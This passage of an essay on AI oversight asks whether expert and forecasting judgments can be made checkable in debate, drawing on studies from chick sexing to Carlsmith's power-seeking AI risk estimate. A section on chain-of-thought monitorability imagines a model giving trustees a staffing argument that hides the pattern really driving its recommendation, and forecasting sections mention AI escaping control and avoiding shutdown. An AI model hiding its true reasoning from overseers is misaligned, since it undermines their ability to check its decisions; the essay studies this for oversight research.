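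Sensitive debate fits the decision about Damariscotta's ward less well, because it needs everyone to agree at the start on a rule for combining the subclaims, and the trustees have none. They could list thirty considerations and close the ward if at least twenty favoured closure, but then whoever wrote the list would largely have made the decision.

Close decisions are a problem even with an agreed rule. If Alice has 22 questionnaire replies instead of 100, the evidence comes to 0.2, or a probability of 55%. Three fake replies would reverse the conclusion, and checking one reply at random would catch a fake only 14% of the time. Li and colleagues think it natural to distrust an argument that depends so heavily on individual fuzzy judgments. But a board may have to act even when the evidence is nearly balanced, and Alice could not win under a strict limit on sensitivity even if she were right.

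Alice may also not know whether some of the subclaims are true. For example, she cannot know whether a fourth obstetrician would stay for five years, and neither protocol gives the judge a way to find out. A model that has learned a quick and reliable rule from a vast amount of data may be in the same position as Barnes and Christiano's experts, because a version of its reasoning that a person could check might be too long even for the model to write out.

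Finally, both protocols treat the human answer at the end of the path as correct. For the claim that 130 births a year are too few, that answer would have to come from clinicians. A board could ask thirty of them and count the replies, so that any one person's mistake would affect the argument less. A spot check could confirm what one clinician had said, but not whether thirty people with similar training had reached their views independently.

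## Can tacit expertise be put into words?

A hospital board would find it easier to assess thirty clinicians' shared opinion that 130 births a year were too few if one of them could write down what it was based on. But putting expertise into words can mean several things, and a judge in a debate needs one in particular.

A rule reproduces an expert's accuracy if following it gives the right answer about as often as the expert does. For a maternity ward, the rule might be a formula predicting complications from the number of births, the number of surgeons and the distance to the next hospital. A rule can be taught if novices who learn it get better at the task. A reason lets a judge check a particular decision if the judge can confirm that the reason is true of that case and supports the answer.

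A judge can have an accurate formula, a way to train people, or a reason for a particular decision without having the other two. A formula may predict well without showing what is wrong with a particular ward. A trainee may improve by watching a hundred births without ever hearing a rule. "The only surgeon retires in March" may settle one decision but be useless for the next. Debate depends on reasons that apply to the particular decision, while most experiments on tacit expertise have measured accuracy or teaching.

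### When one visible feature gives the answer

Chick sexing is a favourite example of a skill that people have but can't explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks on the day they hatch, before spending money on feed. A professional sexer turns out the opening under the chick's tail, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and is right more than 98% of the time. Expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide (Horsey, *The art of chicken sexing*, 2002).

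In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) looked for a rule for telling male chicks from females. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published set of 18 pictures without seeing the difference. The two psychologists then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump there was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram of this during training.

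The researchers showed the pictures to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task, who got 60.5% right when guessing would have given 50%. About half of them then spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bump and which shapes to look for. Their accuracy on the same pictures, in a new order, rose to 84%. The others tried again without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' full-time experience got 72%.

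This doesn't mean that a minute's reading can replace 24 years of work, because the pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a sexer holding a live chick can squeeze the bump to see its shape better. Weighting the pictures by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%, still far below the 99.4% that the professionals reported as their best at work. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correctly sexed chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right less than about 97% of the time lost money.

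The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. Much of that extra time went on rare types. The shape of the bump is not apparent in some of these, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought that sexers recognise those by matching them to types they have seen before. The sheet could probably replace much of the early training but little of the later training. The researchers suggested that an album of labelled rare types might shorten the later training too.

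For a common type of chick, the sheet meets all three standards. It let novices match the professionals' accuracy on the pictures, they learned it at once, and a farmer who doubts that a chick is male can check whether the bump is round. However, the farmer would tend to repeat the professionals' mistakes. After novices read the sheet, the correlation between their accuracy on each picture and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so the two groups tended to find the same pictures hard. All five professionals mistook one female for a male because her bump looked rounded in the photograph, and a reader following the sheet would have made the same mistake.

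A judge who checks experts against their own rule can therefore catch a careless mistake but not a fault in the rule. Chick sexers could find such faults because they settled disagreements by cutting the chick open. A hospital board has no similar way to check whether 130 births are too few.

### When many signs have to be weighed

Few expert judgments depend on a single visible feature. A psychologist predicting whether a patient will relapse may consider the patient's history, test results, family and manner. Since Paul Meehl's review in 1954, researchers have compared people who weigh such signs in their heads with formulas that weigh them in a fixed way. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 of these comparisons from studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did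 substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

A formula can match clinicians without putting their expertise into words. Its weights usually come from the results of past cases, and it may use different signs from those clinicians notice. But it does provide an agreed rule for combining considerations, which Newman's historians lacked. Its inputs may still depend on human judgment. If a nurse rates how agitated a patient seems, the formula sets the rating's weight, but a judge who checks the arithmetic still has to trust the nurse's rating.

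Formulas can also leave out a decisive fact. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician's reason fits in one sentence and anyone can check it, but broken legs are too rare among cinemagoers for the formula to include them. Debate handles such reasons well, because the opponent only has to mention them. However, clinicians do not seem to find many such facts. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews, where unusual facts would be most likely to come up.

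Emergency medicine provides some of the best evidence on the other side. When doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, they estimate how likely it is before choosing tests. They can rely on their own impression or use a written score that adds up points for factors such as a fast pulse or recent surgery. In 2013, Penaloza and colleagues compared the two in 1,038 French and Belgian patients, 31% of whom had a clot. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors, some still in training, had rated each patient's likelihood of a clot as low, moderate or high from their own impression, and the researchers calculated the scores afterwards.

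The doctors did better than both scores. Suppose someone picks one patient with a clot and one without, at random. The doctors' impressions would rank the patient with the clot higher 81% of the time, counting ties as half. The Wells score would do so 71% of the time, and the revised Geneva score 66%. The doctors rated about 446 patients as low likelihood, and about 34 of them had a clot. The revised Geneva score gave a low rating to only about 270 patients, about 35 of whom had a clot. The doctors therefore reassured many more people without overlooking more clots. (A low rating normally leads to a blood test, so it doesn't mean sending the patient home.)

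The doctors and the scores often disagreed about the same patient, so the doctors were not simply adding up the points in their heads. They had examined the patients, and a short list of items leaves out much of what an examination shows. The Wells score partly allows for this by giving three of its 12.5 points for the doctor's opinion that a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis, so even this written score contains an unexplained judgment. The revised Geneva score, which has no such item, did worst.

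Pooled results from 52 studies with 55,268 patients are less favourable to the doctors, showing little difference between the methods. Doctors using unaided judgment flagged 85% of the patients who had a clot and correctly cleared 51% of those who did not. With the Wells score at its lower cut-off, the figures were 84% and 58%. The French and Belgian result may be partly due to the particular doctors studied, or to the researchers having to reconstruct the scores from records.

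Even if the result is correct, it shows only that two existing scores failed to match the doctors' accuracy. Someone might still identify what the doctors noticed and add it to a better score. But the result does suggest that requiring a reason for every decision can reduce accuracy. A reviewer can check a patient's score item by item, but has nothing to check when a doctor writes only "high". If the doctors really are better at sorting patients, a hospital that accepted only the written score would make its decisions easier to review but less accurate.

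### Learning the rule from what experts do

When experts can't report what they rely on, someone else may be able to infer it from their decisions. Biederman and Shiffrar did this with one expert and a set of pictures. A language model can read hundreds of examples at once. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could turn those examples into useful advice.

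The study used conversations between maths tutors and children in the first to fifth grades, each ending with a mistake by the child. Each mistake had one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. In one conversation, a child said that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, had 10 left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

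An earlier team interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their accounts into three steps, in which a tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it, each time picking from a list of options. Cho and colleagues gave 320 conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract how the experts thought. It wrote eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write one guide without seeing any conversations and another from the conversations but limited to three steps.

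They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths, 100 for each of five groups. They excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. Each group saw the same three worked examples and received one of the guides or none. Everyone wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell short of the experts' score on the same mistakes.

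| Guidance | Novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step guide scored 0.52 points closer to the experts than novices with the experts' own three steps. The eight-step group scored slightly higher than the experts, but the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the experiment doesn't establish that these novices matched the experts. Part of the eight-step guide's advantage may come from its format, since GPT-4o's three-step guide drew on the same conversations but did no better than the experts' account. A longer list was not enough by itself, since the nine-step guide written without conversations didn't give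 the same advantage.

The eight-step guide clearly outscored the experts' three steps on caring, by 0.82 points, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The eight-step guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide written without conversations.

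This probably isn't tacit knowledge. Expert tutors can surely say that children need encouragement, and the interview-based framework mentions it, though only as one of many options. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, they scored about as well overall with general teaching tips from two college websites as with the guidance drawn from experts, and one set of tips produced higher scores for caring. The expert-based guidance led to higher scores for usefulness than either set of tips, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so it seems to have contained something specific to teaching maths.

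The scoring is another reason for caution, because GPT-4o both wrote the guides and graded the replies. Cho and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the grading with Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company. They also asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which presumably matters most for learning maths. The experiment shows that the guidance changed what novices wrote, but no child read any of the replies, so we don't know whether pupils would have learned more.

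It is therefore better evidence about teaching a skill than about checking a decision. A supervisor could use the eight steps to confirm that a reply praises the child's effort and asks a question. But whether it is the right question depends on what the child has misunderstood. The guide's advice for finding that out is to read the child's answer carefully and identify the mistake, and people who can already do that need the guide less.

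When the expert is an AI system, researchers can study its internal workings as well as its behaviour. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a search of AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that people might not have. The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

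Four grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 of these puzzles each. They solved some unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried new ones. All four scored higher in the last stage than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. If the puzzles were split evenly, each stage had 12 to 16, so the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle and the largest about five. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning to expect the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers also describe a case in which the learning failed.

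The grandmasters learned the concepts from positions and AlphaZero's moves, without any explanation in words, much as trainee chick sexers learn from live birds. This fits Polanyi's view that people can pass on a skill without stating it. The experiment also shows that people can acquire knowledge that a machine developed without any human examples. How much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way is unknown, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that another AI system could not learn.

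A grandmaster who has absorbed such a concept may well judge AlphaZero's moves better, which helps with supervision. But the grandmaster still has no argument to give a club player who asks why a move is good. They could play the position out and see who wins, but most decisions outside chess can't be checked that way. The learners were also among the best players in the world. A hospital trustee is much further from an experienced obstetrician than these grandmasters were from AlphaZero, at least in knowledge of the subject's basic ideas.

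### Reasoning that models don't write down

Until recently, language models solved hard problems mostly by writing out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before answering. This text was never a complete or fully reliable record, but it gave supervisors of AI systems an advantage that a midwife's supervisors lack, because a person or another model could read it and sometimes see where an answer came from.

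That advantage is shrinking. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning shows. Models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Later training can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to reveal less as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also do more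 reasoning without writing it down.

Debate can still work after this change, because a debater's argument can prove an answer without matching the reasoning that led to it.

The origin of an answer matters more when the argument supports the answer without proving it, as with most of the reasons for closing a ward. Suppose a model recommends closure because of a pattern it found in thousands of hospital records, but argues from staffing because trustees find staffing easier to follow. The trustees can check every figure it cites, but they may accept a moderately good argument because they trust the model's overall judgment, without knowing that this judgment depends on a pattern that might not apply to Damariscotta. A written chain of thought might have mentioned the pattern, and the opposing debater could then have attacked it.

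Researchers can partly make up for this by questioning a model far more extensively than they could question a midwife. They can describe the same ward thousands of times, changing the number of births, the length of the drive or the age of the surgeon, and record when the recommendation changes. If it switches from closing the ward to keeping it open at 180 births, they have found a rule that reproduces the model's behaviour. They could quickly teach this rule to the trustees, who would still need a reason to believe that 180 is the right number.

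## Can forecasts be justified step by step?

Whether 180 births is the right cut-off depends partly on how wards above and below it will fare, which nobody can prove in advance. A forecaster can still split the question into parts, estimate each part and state how the estimates combine. The judge can then dispute one estimate at a time. This helps only if splitting the question doesn't make the forecast worse and the judge can tell good estimates from bad ones.

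### When the parts are easier than the whole

A person may have no idea how many bushels of wheat the world grows in a year, but might make a better estimate by multiplying estimates of the world's population and the wheat grown per person. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this approach on 280 people recruited through an advertisement in a university newspaper. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated components that the researchers had chosen. The table shows the typical error as a ratio, so an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low counts as 10.

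| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
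| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six quantities run into the millions or billions, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them. The median improvement was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain of roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities.

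The researchers expected splitting to work when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. The wheat question met these conditions, but the question about Argentine immigrants did not, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. When the parts are multiplied, errors in the same direction compound. Two factors that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high, and six that are each 20% too low give about a quarter of the right answer.

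Splitting an estimate into parts mostly prevented enormous mistakes. It made people slightly less overconfident, but it did not make them right more often. Those who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. Those who worked from parts expected 32.6%, and 9.0% did.

A hospital board is less likely to make enormous mistakes in most of the forecasts it needs. Splitting helped people avoid estimating numbers they had no feel for, but people have some feel for the chance that an obstetrician will stay for five years. Splitting might help more with very rare events, such as a mother dying on the road to Brunswick, but the experiment didn't test very small quantities. It also used facts that the researchers could look up, whereas the board would have to predict how a new doctor will like Damariscotta.

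### A table that anyone can check

Forecasters often have to weigh evidence for and against several possibilities instead of multiplying quantities. Intelligence agencies teach a procedure for this called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent". The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and judges the one with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

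In principle, this is close to what debate needs. Each cell is a small claim that an opponent can challenge, and anyone can check the addition. But the rule discards evidence. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it, giving ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. A second hypothesis with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 would beat it, although almost nothing supports the second.

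After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, a US law of 2004 required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that hardly anyone had tested whether the techniques worked. They ran an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months in the job. Half received their organisation's training in the technique and had to use it. The rest worked however they liked and were trained afterwards.

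The task was to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40. They also knew which of the traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, gives 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

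Analysts who used the technique missed these probabilities by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the technique did harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written work in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. Nine of the 25 trained analysts named Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion. Someone choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time.

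The technique did help analysts judge individual traits. Trained analysts' ratings of each trait's usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of it, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But this did not lead them to a better conclusion. One reason is that the technique does not account for the tribes' sizes. Only three of the trained analysts considered these, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

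The tables were also a poor guide to how the analysts decided. Although the analysts were trained to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, just five of the 25 did so, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it. In nine cases, the analyst's final conclusion did not match their own table. A supervisor could have checked every rating in those tables and learned little about why the analysts chose the tribes they did. All 16 untrained analysts whose work Dhami and colleagues could assess reached the conclusion that their notes supported.

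Splitting the possibilities caused another error. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average among the trained analysts and 154% among the others. When the same people gave one probability that the man came from a friendly group and another that he came from a hostile group, the two added up to almost exactly 100%. People tend to find some support for each possibility they consider separately, so a longer list raises the total.

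Simple arithmetic corrected much of this. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four figures by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, which reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Part of that last gain came from averaging away extreme answers, since averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes better, and averaging random numbers did not. A board could correct its own forecasts the same way, but the resulting number would be one that none of its advisers had argued for.

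*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested whether Heuer's technique is more useful when the evidence is vague, as it usually is in intelligence work. In the study, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist, using evidence that included phrases such as "highly likely" and informants of varying reliability. Those who used the technique did no better than those who did not on several tests of whether their probabilities were consistent with one another and with their reading of the evidence. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which users of the technique treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious. A table with one row for each item makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, like counting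 100 copies of a campaign letter as 100 independent opinions.

### Six probabilities multiplied together

A forecast about something that has never happened can't be compared with a correct answer, so a judge has to rely more on its steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that AI systems will escape human control and permanently end humanity's prospects by 2070. He divided this event into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

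| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
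| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader learns much more from the split than from "about 5%", because each number comes with reasons that an opponent can dispute. For the fourth premise, for example, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but he doubted that every developer would heed them or that countries would cooperate.

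The reasons do not determine the numbers, though. Carlsmith gives 40% for the third premise after several pages about how hard it is to control what an AI system aims for. A careful reader could accept all his reasons and still choose 30% or 60%, which would make the total 3.9% or 7.7%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

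Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their responses. In twelve public reviews, the overall probability ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose reply to *Learning the prior* raised the worry about rare catastrophic answers, gave 65%.

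The six premises show where Thorstad and Kokotajlo disagree. They gave almost the same probability, 75% and 77%, to the first premise, which is about when advanced AI will arrive. On the third, that safe systems are much harder to build, Thorstad said 0.1% and Kokotajlo 75%. On the fifth, they said 0.5% and 95%. Those two premises alone account for a difference of about 140,000-fold in their final estimates. A debate between them could skip the first premise and start with the third.

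Splitting the forecast also lets a judge see disagreements that don't show in the totals. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the systems would exist by 2070, and a 95% chance that they would do great damage if the first three premises held. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two questions.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term geopolitical questions. Their median overall probability was 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, including 5% for the loss of human power, compared with his 40%. He moved only slightly towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how much a good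 record on short-term questions should count for a question about 2070.

### Whether the number of steps decides the answer

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher and the reviewer with the highest estimate, objected to the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that multiplying stages tends to produce low answers whatever the subject, because people who want to seem reasonable avoid probabilities close to 100%. If they give each step about 50%, three steps produce 12.5% and six produce 1.6%. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these and worries that the format largely determined the estimate. Critics call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy.

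He tested it on himself. With a three-step version of the argument, he gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With the six-step version he got about 69%, even though he knew about the problem and was trying to avoid it.

Soares also showed that the same caution can produce the opposite conclusion. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take safety seriously. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. Soares didn't endorse those figures, but used them to show that whichever outcome has to meet a list of conditions looks unlikely.

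Part of the problem is that steps often have a common cause, and people forget to allow for it. Suppose a ward needs three new doctors to stay, and working conditions are equally likely to turn out good or bad. Each doctor has a 90% chance of staying if conditions are good and 10% if they are bad. Before conditions are known, each doctor has a 50% chance of staying, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The correct chance that all three stay is 36.5%. If the first doctor stays, conditions are probably good, so the chance for the second rises to 82%, and if both stay, the chance for the third rises to 89%. A forecaster who multiplies has to raise the later numbers in this way, which is hard to do intuitively.

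Carlsmith had discussed these dangers in his report. He accepted that people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises came true, that adding premises may lower the total, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one premise was false. To check his answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Because he had tried to make the two versions consistent, the match is only weak evidence that the number of premises had no effect.

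His main reply was that some forecasts do require many things to happen. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and describing this as a single event would only hide the reason. If several steps share a cause, the forecaster should make that cause a separate premise. In the three doctors example, the first question would be whether working conditions will be good. He also doubted that scenarios outside his six premises made up more than half of the risk.

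The reply is right that no rule about the number of steps can replace judgment about how the world is structured. But the judge must then assess whether the forecaster divided the outcome in the right places, and the six probabilities don't show that. Splitting had the opposite effect in the tribe experiment. Dividing an outcome into alternatives tends to inflate its total probability, while dividing it into successive steps may shrink it. A judge can check for either problem by also asking for a direct estimate, or for a second argument that breaks down the opposite outcome. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

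In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises changed. The detailed argument made his original view easy to examine, but a year later it no longer explained his estimate.

### How far argument moves people

If the steps of a forecast can be checked, people who argue about them for long enough should come closer to agreeing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and risk specialists spent about four months making forecasts, writing down their reasons and trying to change one another's minds. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median specialist still gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction, and the median superforecaster 0.4%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the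 specialists' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%.

The institute then studied the disagreement about AI more closely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

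Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The rest of the gap depended on broader expectations, such as how quickly the world changes and how well people respond to new dangers. The groups were much closer on a vaguer question, whether AI would do humanity severe harm within 1,000 years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

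This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that two well-informed opponents can reduce a long-range forecast to a checkable point, because the participants had time and good will and were explicitly looking for such a point. However, they were trying to persuade each other, while a debater needs to persuade only a judge who starts out undecided. Also, nobody knows the right answer, so one group may have been right not to change its view.

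Two judges decided a public debate about the origin of Covid. Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, a project that calculates probabilities for disputed events, bet $100,000 that the virus had probably escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller took the other side and argued that it had spread from animals at a market in Wuhan. They debated for about 15 hours over three sessions and also submitted written material. The judges had scientific training, and both sides had accepted them. In February 2024, both judges decided for Miller.

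This question is about the past, but it resembles a forecast because people must combine uncertain evidence and can't look up the answer. Rootclaim starts with the odds before any evidence and multiplies them by a factor for each item, which is equivalent to adding log-odds. In *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), the writer Scott Alexander compared six people's calculations, including those of the debaters and the judges. The highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. Alexander thought Miller's extreme figure was partly a joke, but the others still differed by a factor of about 10⁷.

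Small disagreements can produce such gaps. If two people differ tenfold on each of seven items, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of ten million. Both may have multiplied correctly, and a judge who checks one item will find only a tenfold disagreement, for example about how surprising it is that the first known cases clustered around one market.

The two judges nevertheless reached the same verdict, so a long debate can settle which side has the better case even when nobody agrees on the odds. That may be enough for a board choosing between two options, but not for a decision that depends on whether a risk is 1% or 0.001%. Because nobody has established where the virus came from, the debate is much stronger evidence that the judges could be persuaded than that their verdict was correct.

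### Reasons as a sign of accuracy

When questions resolve within months, researchers can compare forecasters' reasons with their results. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2022) reports a software analysis of the explanations people wrote in forecasting tournaments. Better forecasters more often cited comparison classes, meaning how often similar things had happened before, and did more to weigh opposing considerations.

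A comparison class is one of the few parts of a forecast that a judge can check immediately. If an adviser says that six of the last ten obstetricians hired by small hospitals in Maine left within five years, a trustee can ask for the list. An opponent can object that those hospitals were more remote than Damariscotta, or that the list omits two doctors who stayed. The judge still has to decide how similar the cases are, but starts from a number that does not depend on anyone's intuition. Most of the trained analysts in the tribe experiment ignored this kind of information.

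Teaching people to think this way appears to help. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that a training module of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in tests across four years of geopolitical tournaments. The gain is modest, and because it came from improving the forecasters, it doesn't show that a judge who reads two rival explanations can pick the better forecast.

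A link between good reasons and accuracy may also disappear once someone is rewarded for the reasons. Human forecasters in those tournaments were scored on outcomes, so they had little to gain from making their explanations look better. A debater trained to win over a judge has an incentive to cite a comparison class and mention the other side, whether or not either affected the forecast. The opponent can expose a badly chosen comparison class, but not an accurate one that had no effect on the forecast.

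Training on outcomes avoids this problem, and AI systems have become much better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which models and people forecast events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model it had tested scored 0.101 on a version of the Brier score that adjusts for question difficulty, where lower is better. It extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

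A board could then choose a model by its score without reading its reasons, at least for questions like those in the test. This is harder for a forecast of whether a new obstetrician will still be in Damariscotta in five years, because the first score would arrive in 2031, long after the model that made the forecast had gone out of use.

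## Can long-horizon strategy be justified in advance?

Whether an early move in a long strategy was wise depends on what everyone does later. The same is true of Go, yet a beginner can settle an argument between experts about a Go move. The program AlphaZero may recommend a move that only a player of similar strength could judge from the board. But the beginner can ask a second copy of the program for its best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, continue until the game ends, and then count the points. Irving and colleagues therefore regarded AlphaZero as already being a debate system, with the rules of Go in place of a human judge.

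One game can't show which of two similarly strong moves is better. If one move wins 55% of games between evenly matched players and another wins 50%, it takes about 1,600 games with each move to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A computer can easily play that many games of Go by resetting the board each time.

MaineHealth cannot do this with its plan to run the hospitals in Damariscotta and Brunswick as one team. People don't agree on when to judge the results, since ten good years might follow a bad first winter. No program reliably simulates how obstetricians, families and insurers will respond. The board also makes the decision only once, and nobody will see how the births would have gone if the ward had stayed open.

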